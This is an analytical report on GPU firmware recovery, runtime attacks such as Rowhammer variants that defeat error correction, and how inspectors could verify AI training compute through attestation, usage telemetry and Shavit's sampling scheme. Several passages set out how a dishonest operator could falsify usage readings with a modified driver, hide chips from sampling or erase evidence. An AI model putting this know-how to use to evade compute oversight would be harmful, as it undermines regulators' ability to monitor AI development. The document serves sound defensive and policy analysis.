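In a GB200 rack, the administrator first updates each compute tray's BMC, then installs a second package for the GPUs, CPUs and other parts. NVIDIA requires a full power cycle between the two updates because the BMC does not have enough memory for another package until it restarts. The administrator can perform this power cycle remotely with one command. In NVIDIA's sample log, the BMC update takes 13 minutes.

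The administrator can update the GPUs' boot firmware only while the tray's operating system is running. If the operating system cannot start, repairing the GPUs requires a separate recovery method.

For the switch trays, NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware* estimates the time for each component:

| Order | Component | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMC | 12 minutes |
| 2 | Programmable logic that the BMC package includes | 2 minutes |
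| 3 | External roots of trust | 15 seconds |
| 4 | Other programmable logic | 10 minutes |
| 5 | BIOS, with its root of trust | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| 6 | NVOS, including the NVSwitch firmware | 10 minutes |

That is 38.5 minutes, not counting restarts. This NVIDIA manual calls for one power cycle at the end, while NVIDIA's rack guide adds another right after the BMC update. Following the rack guide is more cautious and adds only a few minutes.

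The power shelves' controllers have a primary and a backup copy of their firmware, and the administrator updates the backup first. If that update fails, the shelf still has a working primary copy. Updating a power supply turns it off for a while, so NVIDIA recommends leaving the rack idle.

### When one check blocks the repair of another

Different protections can interfere with each other. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last modified in July 2025, describes a failed update to the external root of trust of an H100 in Dell's XE8640 server. The update program ran under Linux and needed direct access to the GPU over PCIe, which Linux blocked because the server's secure boot was on. Dell's solution was to turn secure boot off, install the update, and turn secure boot back on.

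The GPU checks its own firmware separately from the server's secure boot, so Dell's advice should not make the GPU accept unsigned firmware. But it leaves secure boot off while an administrator changes low-level GPU firmware, so malicious software that secure boot would have stopped could start on the main processor. The administrator might also forget to turn secure boot back on, particularly when updating hundreds of servers.

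An operator could reduce the risk by disconnecting the server from other networks during the update and checking its settings afterwards. Updating through the BMC, as NVIDIA's DGX B200 procedure does, would avoid the conflict with Linux. An operator could plausibly tell an inspector that secure boot was off for maintenance and cite a manufacturer's article in support, so the inspector should require advance notice and a fresh attestation afterwards.

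*DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a similar conflict on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. The owner reports that the GPU worked for more than 40 hours, until a large language model filled the memory and the owner had to force the power off. At every later start, the driver timed out waiting for the SEC2 security processor, and the GPU's main firmware never started.

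NVIDIA's support staff first suspected the driver or its setup and requested a diagnostic test, but secure boot blocked the test's unsigned driver. The owner could not turn secure boot off because the faulty GPU no longer displayed the settings screen, and the computer has no BMC to provide another way to reach it. After about a week, NVIDIA agreed to take the machine back. The owner cites an earlier thread with the same error, in which NVIDIA's system recovery also failed and that machine went back too.

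These anecdotes concern a desktop product and provide no evidence of how often data-centre GPUs fail. The firmware may not even have been corrupt, since a hardware fault could produce the same timeout.

### What recovery cannot promise

An outdated recovery image may restore the flaw that let the attacker in. Rollback counters can block such an image, but then the device may have nothing left to start. The Open Compute Project lets devices keep a separate counter for recovery firmware, so they can still start, but this can leave an older version usable. The safest approach is to use the older image only to fetch a current one, and to keep the device off the main network until it has attested to the new version.

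**It may erase the evidence.** Regenscheid's warning about overwritten firmware applies to other storage too. The NVIDIA rack guide includes commands to erase the storage of the management controllers and main processors. NVIDIA requires this after anyone uses a debug token, which unlocks features for troubleshooting. This is good practice, but a dishonest operator could use it to destroy evidence while appearing to do routine maintenance. An inspector would want copies of the logs stored where the operator cannot erase them.

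Recovery repairs one device at a time, so it may miss a compromised neighbour. If an intruder controls the BMC and has changed the BIOS, restoring only the BIOS lets the intruder attack it again. The operator should first restore the management servers that distribute the images, then the BMCs, and then the devices that the BMCs control.

**Recovery depends on a working root of trust.** No firmware image can repair a damaged ROM or a wrongly burned fuse. Even intact firmware may not start if the chip no longer has a valid record of whose signature to accept. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* covers chips whose stored ownership record is missing or corrupt. The chip waits for an outside system to supply a backup of the record or to prove its authority by answering a cryptographic challenge. If neither works, the chip stops with a fatal error, and the operator probably has to replace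 it.

### Restoring a cluster of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose an intruder has altered firmware across a cluster of 139 GB200 racks, with 10,008 GPUs in 2,502 compute trays. The operator has already cleaned its management servers and can update all the trays in a rack at once. The time for the first step below comes from NVIDIA's sample log, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step for each compute tray | Minutes |
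|---|---|
| Install the BMC package | 13 |
| Power-cycle and restart | 10 |
| Install the package for GPUs and processors | 25 |
| Power-cycle and restart | 10 |
| Update the network cards and restart | 12 |
| Check attestations and run a short test | 20 |
| **Total** | **90** |

The switch trays take less time than this, so the operator can update them in parallel. Suppose also that the training run needs the whole cluster, so every GPU sits idle until the last rack is ready. The total idle time then depends mainly on how many racks the operator restores at a time.

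| Plan | Batches | Hours | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten racks at a time | 14 | 21 | 210,168 |
| One rack, then ten, then the other 128 | 3 | 4.5 | 45,036 |
| All racks at once | 1 | 1.5 | 15,012 |

Restoring everything at once would lose the fewest GPU-hours if it works, but a faulty image could then disable the entire cluster. The second plan seems the best compromise, because the first eleven racks would probably reveal a serious problem. If the operator could run smaller jobs on the racks not being updated, restoring ten at a time would also lose only about 15,000 GPU-hours.

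The last batch might take longer than 90 minutes because of the time needed to transfer the files. An NVOS image is 2.3 gigabytes, and 128 racks have 1,152 switch trays. One server sending at 10 gigabits per second would need 35 minutes to supply them all, so the operator should use several servers or send the files in advance.

Trays that fail to recover remotely could take much longer to restore. If 1 per cent fail, technicians have to repair about 25 trays by hand. At two hours per tray, five technicians would finish in 10 hours, more than twice as long as the three-batch update. If the intruder had disabled remote recovery on every tray, they would need about 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks of working around the clock. An operator should therefore deliberately corrupt a few spare trays and practise restoring them remotely before it has to restore the whole cluster.

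## What can go wrong after a verified start

A cluster that passes every check after a restore can still misbehave later. Verified boot checks firmware only as it loads, but a GPU in a long training run may not restart for weeks. During that time, the GPU handles commands from its driver and programs from its users, and either could make genuine firmware do something its maker never intended.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a new attestation report show it? |
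|---|---|---|
| Someone exploits a bug in signed firmware | A malformed command makes the resource manager run an attacker's code | Probably not, because the hash describes the firmware as it loaded |
| Someone changes a setting | An administrator turns off memory error correction | Only if the GPU measures that setting |
| A fault or an attack changes memory | A flipped bit gives one program access to another's data | No |
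| Someone takes over the driver | The driver sends valid but harmful commands | No, because the GPU cannot measure the driver |

Signed firmware can still have bugs. For example, the flaws NVIDIA disclosed in its BlueField cards in July 2026 were in genuine firmware. An attacker who compromises the driver doesn't need a bug in the GPU, because the driver normally controls the GPU's memory and sends commands to its firmware.

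### Testing the H100's protection while it runs

NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine and GPU from a hostile server. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, tested the mode on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, using one GPU at a time.

The researchers assumed that the attacker controls everything on the server outside the virtual machine, including the BMC, and can install different GPU firmware, but cannot open the chip's package. To observe the running system, they added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers. For the closed parts, they substituted modified libraries and observed what passed through them.

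The first experiment examined the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to operate a device. The server normally reaches these through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. A program read the whole window four bytes at a time, making 4,194,304 reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 reads (0.02 per cent) did, while 99.78 per cent returned zero and the rest gave errors.

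The protection therefore hides nearly everything. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the server can still manage the GPU. It has not published what most registers do, and Gu and colleagues call on it to explain the 1,042 that are open. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them an attacker could change.

The second set of experiments covered six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU, all of which pass through memory or connections that the attacker can observe.

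| Data path | What an attacker can see or change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Message headers and positions in the queue | The attacker can follow activity, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers between the driver and the GSP | How long each transfer takes | Timing hints at the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | Low risk, because faults are rare |
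| Memory shared between processor and GPU | The queue for one set-up channel | Limited, because the GPU checks signatures on the commands themselves |
| Erasing GPU memory after use | The commands and the "finished" signals | The attacker cannot alter the commands but might fake the signals |
| Customers' own GPU programs | Unknown | NVIDIA's software for this path is closed |

The most serious weakness is in the first path, where the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their messages but not the headers. To find the headers, an attacker needs a table of addresses stored somewhere in the server's memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can find the table by checking one location in every 4,096 bytes until one contains its own address.

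The headers can reveal the type of command the driver is sending. Two other exposed fields record which message to read next and where to write the next one, so changing them might make the GSP skip or repeat a command. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the leak but only inferred that this tampering would work. If firmware sent usage readings over the same path, an operator might be able to suppress some of them.

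For the second path, they timed 4,394 transfers. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which all took about the same time.

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and queue positions as well as the contents, and either making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. They reported all their security findings to NVIDIA. Newer drivers have separate keys for the commands that erase memory, but the key that could encrypt those commands is still unused.

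The researchers could not read the firmware inside the GPU or the software that sends customers' programs and data to it. For that software's data path, which carries the AI model and its training data, they could only reason about what NVIDIA ought to protect.

### Settings that change without new firmware

Product Reconfiguration Control is NVIDIA's system for changing GPU settings, called "knobs". These include error correction, confidential mode, and whether several virtual machines can share the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which the GPU stores in a small memory called the InfoROM.

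It is unclear which of these settings attestation covers. Some of the 64 records in an H100's report describe configuration, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published a list of the settings they include. An inspector with a test GPU could find out by changing one setting at a time, restarting, and comparing the reports. If turning off error correction changed none of the 64 records, the inspector could not use attestation to detect that it was off.

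An inspector could instead check directly whether error correction is on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that users can do this from the main processor or through the BMC. Both belong to the operator, so the result is useful to an honest administrator but weak evidence for an inspector.

The InfoROM may not be secure against the operator either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a program that anyone can download to rewrite it on an RTX A6000 workstation card, so that the card would not retire faulty memory during their experiments. Newer data-centre GPUs may prevent this, but an inspector should not assume that they do.

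Even complete coverage would leave a gap between checks. An operator could pass a check at 9 a.m., change a setting, restart, and restore the original setting before the next day's check. Checking at unpredictable times would make this riskier for the operator.

### Flipping bits by hammering memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a grid of rows. Reading one row very often can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. In an attack called Rowhammer, an attacker uses this effect to change data they have no permission to write, without altering the firmware file or its signature.

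Researchers had studied Rowhammer attacks on CPU memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated one on a separate graphics card. The experiments produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flip cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 1 per cent.

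Three attacks published in spring 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. If a bit flip in a page table gives an attacker's program control of the table, the program can read and change everything in the GPU's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how two of these attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, then took over the server's main memory.

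Those two attacks fail if the server's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach, is switched on. The third, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works even then. It used the hijacked GPU to write false values into memory that NVIDIA's driver was allowed to share with it. The driver trusted those values, and its bugs then gave the attacker full control of the server. Under SP 800-193, firmware should treat what the main processor sends as untrusted, and *GPUBreach* shows that the driver needs to treat data from the GPU the same way.

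GPUThor, from August 2026, produces far more bit flips. Memory chips try to prevent flips by detecting rows that are read too often and refreshing their neighbours, so attackers also read decoy rows to divert this defence from the real targets. Earlier attacks read the decoys about as often as the targets. GPUThor reads the targets up to 6.6 times as often, by spreading the requests across separate groups of threads so that the GPU does not merge them.

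| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | A badly degraded AI model | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | The whole server, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | The whole server, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | The whole server, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | The whole server, even with error correction on | No |

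The most vulnerable card that Lin, Qu and colleagues tested, an RTX A5000, had 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte. With error correction off, the full attack took about a minute on each of their four cards.

#### How GPUThor gets past error correction

The A6000's error correction adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the GPU flips a fourth, correct bit and continues with corrupted data.

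Attackers can also exploit two flips. The GPU detects the error and shuts down its programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and the attack needs less than one millisecond of that time. In tests on four sections of an A6000's memory with error correction on, Lin and colleagues found 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. Of the 94, 26 were usable for an attack. The missed error let them take over the server even with the IOMMU on, whereas the detected ones worked only with it off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and running the attack took less than two minutes.

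An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can crash the A6000 about once an hour. After nine such errors in one section of memory, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement. An operator could deliberately cause these errors as an excuse to remove a GPU from an inspector's list.

#### Which GPUs are at risk

In the GPUThor tests, bit flips occurred only on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the chip. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A30, which has HBM, or on several newer cards with GDDR memory.

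No public experiment appears to have used Rowhammer to flip bits on an H100 or B200, but that doesn't show that these GPUs are immune. In about a year, researchers went from eight known bit flips on the A6000 to more than 100,000 per gigabyte by finding a better hammering pattern, with no change to the hardware. NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

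#### The cost of protection

Error correction takes up 6.25 per cent of memory on these workstation cards and slows them by up to 10 per cent. Lin, Yan and colleagues report that two cloud companies offered cards with error correction off by default. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that have error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance, summarised by the US research computing network OSG (2026), recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together. NVIDIA also advises administrators to watch for corrected errors and unexpected resets, and warns that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. The A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, which limits monitoring.

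Stronger fixes need new hardware or a different driver. Memory chips could count how often software reads each row, but researchers have not measured the overhead on GPUs. The driver could keep page tables well away from users' data, or restrict the small blocks of memory that help an attacker position the page tables. That restriction could make some memory access up to 256 times slower. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the release date for the attack code, so operators of vulnerable cards should not wait for new hardware.

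### Isolation and repeated checks

Isolation limits who can attack a running GPU. Giving each customer whole GPUs keeps other customers' programs off them. Confidential mode keeps the server's owner out of most of the GPUs' memory but slows training somewhat. Neither measure helps against an attack from inside the protected virtual machine, and an operator that trains its own models controls that machine.

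Repeated attestation adds little overhead, but it won't detect an intruder in the running firmware if the GPU only resends the hashes it took at start-up. Hashing the running firmware again would detect changed code but miss changed data, such as a false usage count.

Restarting is cruder but more effective against an intruder in memory, because the GPU loads and checks its firmware again. If a daily restart took ten minutes, the operator would lose about 0.7 per cent of its computing time. The intruder could return through the same bug, though, so the operator would also have to patch it.

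### Recording the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation checks the path a program takes through its code as it runs. Before the program starts, the verifier maps every permitted jump from one block of code to another. The program then records the blocks it passes through, and the verifier looks for jumps that are not on the map. An attacker can overwrite a return address in memory to make the program take a forbidden jump without altering its code, and this method is designed to detect that.

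In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, extended the method to GPUs. A GPU can run thousands of threads at once, far too many to record separately. But it runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp all execute the same instruction, so one record can cover up to 32 threads. WarpGuard also records which GPU program the main processor launched, from where and with what settings. Without this record, an attacker could swap in a different genuine program, and its path would look normal.

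They tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. It detected a known attack that overwrites a return address, but with a large slowdown.

| Workload | Slowdown when recording every block | Slowdown when recording only function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPU benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times (average 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (average 26.7) |
| Eight AI models answering queries | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

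Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, and it may be acceptable for a robot that needs only a few answers a second. It is too high for a training cluster, since even the lowest overhead measured on an AI workload would nearly double the number of GPUs needed for the same work. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware that records jumps on ordinary processors adds less than 5 per cent overhead, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for its GPUs.

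WarpGuard also leaves several attacks open. It keeps its records in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter them before the verifier collects them. The prototype cannot cover programs that AI software such as PyTorch generates as it runs, because nobody can map them in advance. Lindenmeier and colleagues added an unused call to the target function of their test attack so that WarpGuard would monitor that function, which suggests that a jump into unmonitored code might leave no record.

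A bigger obstacle for an inspector is that WarpGuard relies on the integrity of the operating system and GPU driver, both of which the operator controls. It also monitors only the programs that run on the GPU, not the firmware beneath them. To monitor the resource manager in the same way, NVIDIA would have to build the recording into the GPU and sign the results with a key the operator cannot reach.

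## Usage data: from the chip's counters to an inspector

GPUs already have counters that measure their activity. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that lists the H100's counters, which cover arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips. An inspector could in principle use them to estimate how much computation went into a training run. But NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and a reading passes through several layers of software, most of which the operator controls, before it leaves the data centre.

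### One reading, step by step

NVIDIA's monitoring tools collect a reading called tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which a GPU's tensor cores are busy. Tensor cores are the circuits that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in training an AI model. Suppose the true figure for one minute is 0.60, but the operator wants the inspector to see 0.05.

| Step | What happens | Who could change, delay or drop the reading | Does verified boot help? |
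|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Circuits count the busy cycles | The chip's designer | No, because the counter is not firmware |
| GPU firmware | Passes the count to the driver | Anyone who replaces the firmware or exploits a bug in it | Yes, against replacement |
| Driver | Gives the reading to other software on the server | The operator | No, because the GPU does not check the driver |
| Monitoring agent | Collects, stores and sends readings | The operator | No |
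| Network | Carries readings out of the building | The operator, mainly by blocking or delaying them | No |
| Collecting service | Stores readings and shows them to the inspector | Whoever runs the service | No |

Verified boot protects only the firmware step. An operator who wanted to falsify the data would probably alter the driver, because NVIDIA publishes much of its source code. Changing a few lines could make the driver return 0.05 whenever other software reads tensor activity. The server's secure boot might reject the altered driver, but the operator can turn secure boot off. The inspector would then receive a false number even though the GPU was running genuine firmware, the agent was unmodified and the network connection was encrypted.

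Delaying or omitting data is even easier. A server that sends nothing for a week may have a broken network link, or its operator may be hiding a training run.

### Conditions for trusting a usage report

Each of these weak points implies a condition that a usage report has to meet. Firmware integrity supplies only some of them.

| Condition | What can happen otherwise | What firmware integrity supplies |
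|---|---|---|
| The counters are accurate | A restart resets the total, or the counter misses some kinds of arithmetic | Nothing |
| The firmware is honest | The firmware reports a lower count than the hardware recorded | Most of this, unless the maker signs dishonest firmware or someone exploits a bug after start-up |
| The GPU signs readings before they leave its trusted part | The driver or agent changes them | A protected place to do the signing, if the maker writes firmware that uses it |
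| The readings are fresh and have no gaps | The operator resends a quiet day's readings or leaves out a busy week | Honest handling of nonces and running totals, if the firmware has them |
| The list of chips is complete | Chips that are not on the list do the work | Nothing |
| The inference from readings to workload is sound | The inspector mistakes a weather simulation for training, or the reverse | Nothing |

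A GPU could meet the signing and freshness conditions by adding usage to the attestation report it already produces:

signed report = Sign(attestation key; nonce, firmware measurements, number of restarts, running total)

The nonce shows that the report is new, and the firmware measurements show which code did the counting. The count is a running total, so if the operator discards a week of reports, the next one still includes that week's work.

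The total has to survive a loss of power, or the operator could erase it by cutting the power just before each report. The inspector would detect this from the number of restarts but still would not know how much work the GPU had done. Anyone who extracted the attestation key could sign any total.

### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects

The closest existing system is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which gathers readings from data-centre GPUs and displays them on a web page. NVIDIA made it generally available in May, for free (NVIDIA, 2026). It is mainly for cloud companies that want to spot overheating, failing parts and idle GPUs, and it seems well suited to that.

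The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* explains that the agent gets its GPU readings from NVIDIA's management software on the same server. The agent keeps them in a local database and can export them to NVIDIA's service over an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
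|---|---|---|
| Firmware and configuration measurements | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Tensor activity, utilisation and memory use | The agent, through the management software | No |
| Power draw and total energy | The agent, through the management software | No |
| Bytes sent over NVLink and PCIe | The agent, through the management software | No |
| GPU serial number and VBIOS version | The agent | No, though attestation gives separate evidence of both identity and version |
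| Public IP address | The agent | No |
| Name of the site, or "compute zone" | The operator | No |

Some readings would need changes before an inspector could use them. The energy total, for example, covers only the period since the driver was last reloaded, so an operator can reset it. Tensor activity is a share of cycles, so the inspector would have to convert it into operations. The agent reports half-precision, integer and double-precision tensor work separately, which would help with the conversion because a GPU performs them at different rates.

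The signed evidence comes from a separate pass-or-fail attestation check, which NVIDIA runs daily or on demand. The sample results in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool include the device type, whether secure boot is on, and the driver's version number, but a modified driver can have the same version number as the original.

NVIDIA's documents describe no GPU signature on the usage readings. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the web page shows each machine's integrity result in one tab and its graphs of utilisation, power and temperature in another. An inspector could easily assume that a pass in the first tab also covers the graphs in the second. In the example, the GPU would pass the integrity check while the graph showed 0.05.

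Hopper GPUs can use Fleet Intelligence but not its attestation, so an inspector of an H100 cluster would have to rely solely on the operator's software. On newer GPUs, NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits Fleet Intelligence attestation to systems outside confidential mode, and NVIDIA disables the performance counters inside that mode. It seems an inspector must currently choose between working counters and a protected virtual machine that can attest the driver reading them.

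#### Who can switch it off

The operator can stop the agent with one command. NVIDIA's *Usage* lists a second command that removes the agent's credentials, after which the agent exports nothing until someone enrols it again. The operator can also choose which components the agent monitors and change the site name. NVIDIA warns in its troubleshooting advice that a firewall can block the connection to its servers.

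Operators can also write their own version, because NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code and instructions for building it. Publishing the code was sensible because it lets customers confirm what the agent sends to NVIDIA, but it also shows operators what a convincing false report should look like.

NVIDIA could detect crude falsehoods by comparing a GPU's readings with one another. A GPU that reports a tensor activity of 0.05 should not be drawing full power or sending large amounts of data over NVLink. A careful operator would avoid these contradictions by copying all the readings from a lightly used server and changing the serial numbers.

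#### The requirement of November 2026

NVIDIA first presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service and stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an optional tool would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the requirement is meant to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA has not presented the requirement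 as a way to measure training. An earlier report by TRT World says the tool would estimate location from communication delays.

The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. That is modest compared with the hundreds of thousands that NVIDIA's own cloud service runs. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also reports no enforcement procedures or penalties.

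The requirement partly answers Jacobs's objection, because a neocloud that stops reporting would at least have to explain why. It does much less about chips that never reach a declared data centre. NVIDIA also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but inspections can fail. According to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate on 3 December that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. He also described an investigation of shipments to a company called Megaspeed. NVIDIA got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to see all the boxes, and stopped selling to the company. Huang said NVIDIA had found no evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The agent cannot run on a server in a box, so Fleet Intelligence cannot distinguish a GPU in storage from one that has been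 smuggled abroad and kept offline.

### From utilisation to a legal threshold

Suppose an inspector does receive true readings from a cluster of 10,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and the cluster achieves 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If all of this went into one model, the total would be about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The cluster would have crossed the threshold after 29 days.

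| What the operator reports | Apparent total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 40%, 90 days (the truth) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 9,000 chips | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 5,000 chips | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3,000 chips | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10,000 chips at 12% utilisation | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10,000 chips for 28 days | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total falls in proportion to whatever the operator leaves out. Losing a few hundred chips to broken network links would hardly matter here, though it could matter for a run just above the threshold. To hide this run by omission alone, the operator would have to leave more than two-thirds of the chips out of the report.

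An omission on that scale should show up in the electricity bill. If each chip and its share of the server draw one kilowatt, 10,000 chips use 21.6 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, while 3,000 would use 6.5. A utility's meter does not depend on GPU firmware, and the operator would find it harder to alter than a driver. But the check works only if the unreported chips are on the same site, and the operator could claim that other equipment used the power. Ansari notes that no published study gives the rate of false alarms when inspectors use power to detect training.

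Even a correct total does not show whether the operator used the chips to train one model, train thirty small ones or answer users' questions. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise training from patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity, and Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests used ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises a training run. Their accuracy also falls when an operator spreads a run over several cloud companies.

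### Three hundred random checks

An inspector can test a list of chips by visiting a random sample. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, for instance because the GPU is no longer in the building, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The length of the list hardly affects this chance, so 300 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. The chance falls to about 26 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of the entries are false.

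Hiding the run in the earlier example would involve far more than 1 per cent of the chips. If the operator listed all 10,000 chips but falsely reported 7,000 of them as idle, a random sample of five would have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one of the 7,000. But the inspector would also need a way to tell that the chip's past readings were false, and today's GPUs have no tamper-resistant record of past use. Sampling is therefore better at finding missing chips than at finding false usage reports.

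The operator could more safely leave the 7,000 chips off the list and keep them in another building. The inspector could then check all 3,000 listed chips, and every one would pass, because random sampling from the list never reaches an unlisted chip. The manufacturer's sales records would help, but they become outdated when chips change owners.

### Shavit's checks on training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed collecting evidence about the training itself. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022. The evidence is the model's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts. The scheme works like this:

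1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The firmware hashes it and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends a signed hash to a server the inspector trusts.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and regular checkpoints of the full weights.
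3. The inspector picks chips at random from an international directory of owners, examines them for tampering and reads their hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that led to them.
5. On a separate, isolated cluster that both sides trust, the parties test the transcript and then check whether the run broke any rules.

The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. The hash stops the operator from substituting other weights afterwards.

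Testing a transcript does not require repeating the whole run. The parties start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training, and measure how far the result is from the next checkpoint:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here *W* is the checkpoint in the transcript, *W′* is the result of the repeat, and *ε* is a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because hardware noise prevents two repetitions from matching exactly.

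Shavit also derives how many chips (*s*) an inspector has to examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × (M ÷ T)

- *p* is the desired chance of catching the run.
- *H* is the number of operations that makes a run subject to the rules.
- *a* is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- *T* is the length of the run in days.
- *C* is the number of chips the operator owns.
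- *f* is the average number of copies a chip makes per day.
- *M* is the monitoring period in days.

*H* ÷ *aTC* is the smallest share of the operator's chips that could complete the run in time, and the expression with *e* is the chance that a chip made at least one copy during the period. Their product is the chance that a randomly chosen chip has the evidence. For the cluster of 10,000 chips, a limit of 10²⁵ operations, one copy every ten days and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the inspector would need to examine only about six chips a month.

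Worldwide monitoring would take a substantial but not unprecedented agency. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 examinations a year. At 1,000 per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Catching smaller runs takes many more examinations. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations, the figure is 2.4 million a year among 10 million H100s. The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy made before a run reaches the limit doesn't show that the run exceeded it.

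#### What Shavit assumes

The scheme depends heavily on firmware integrity. The chipmaker must sign only firmware that makes the copies, and the chips must block older versions that do not make them. An operator could postpone the update until just before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips attest at an earlier date that they have installed it. NVIDIA similarly used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining, and the Lapsus$ thieves wanted those limits removed.

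Shavit does not expect these protections to hold against an owner with unlimited physical access. The scheme relies on inspectors finding the damage that most hardware attacks leave behind. Shavit also assumes that an operator will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so the scheme would not deter a government prepared to expel the inspectors.

Several problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and their location varies between training programs. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, which the firmware has no straightforward way to distinguish from training. Shavit concludes that some chips would have to be exempt, which gives an operator an obvious place to hide a training run. Many chips already in use may lack the necessary security features.

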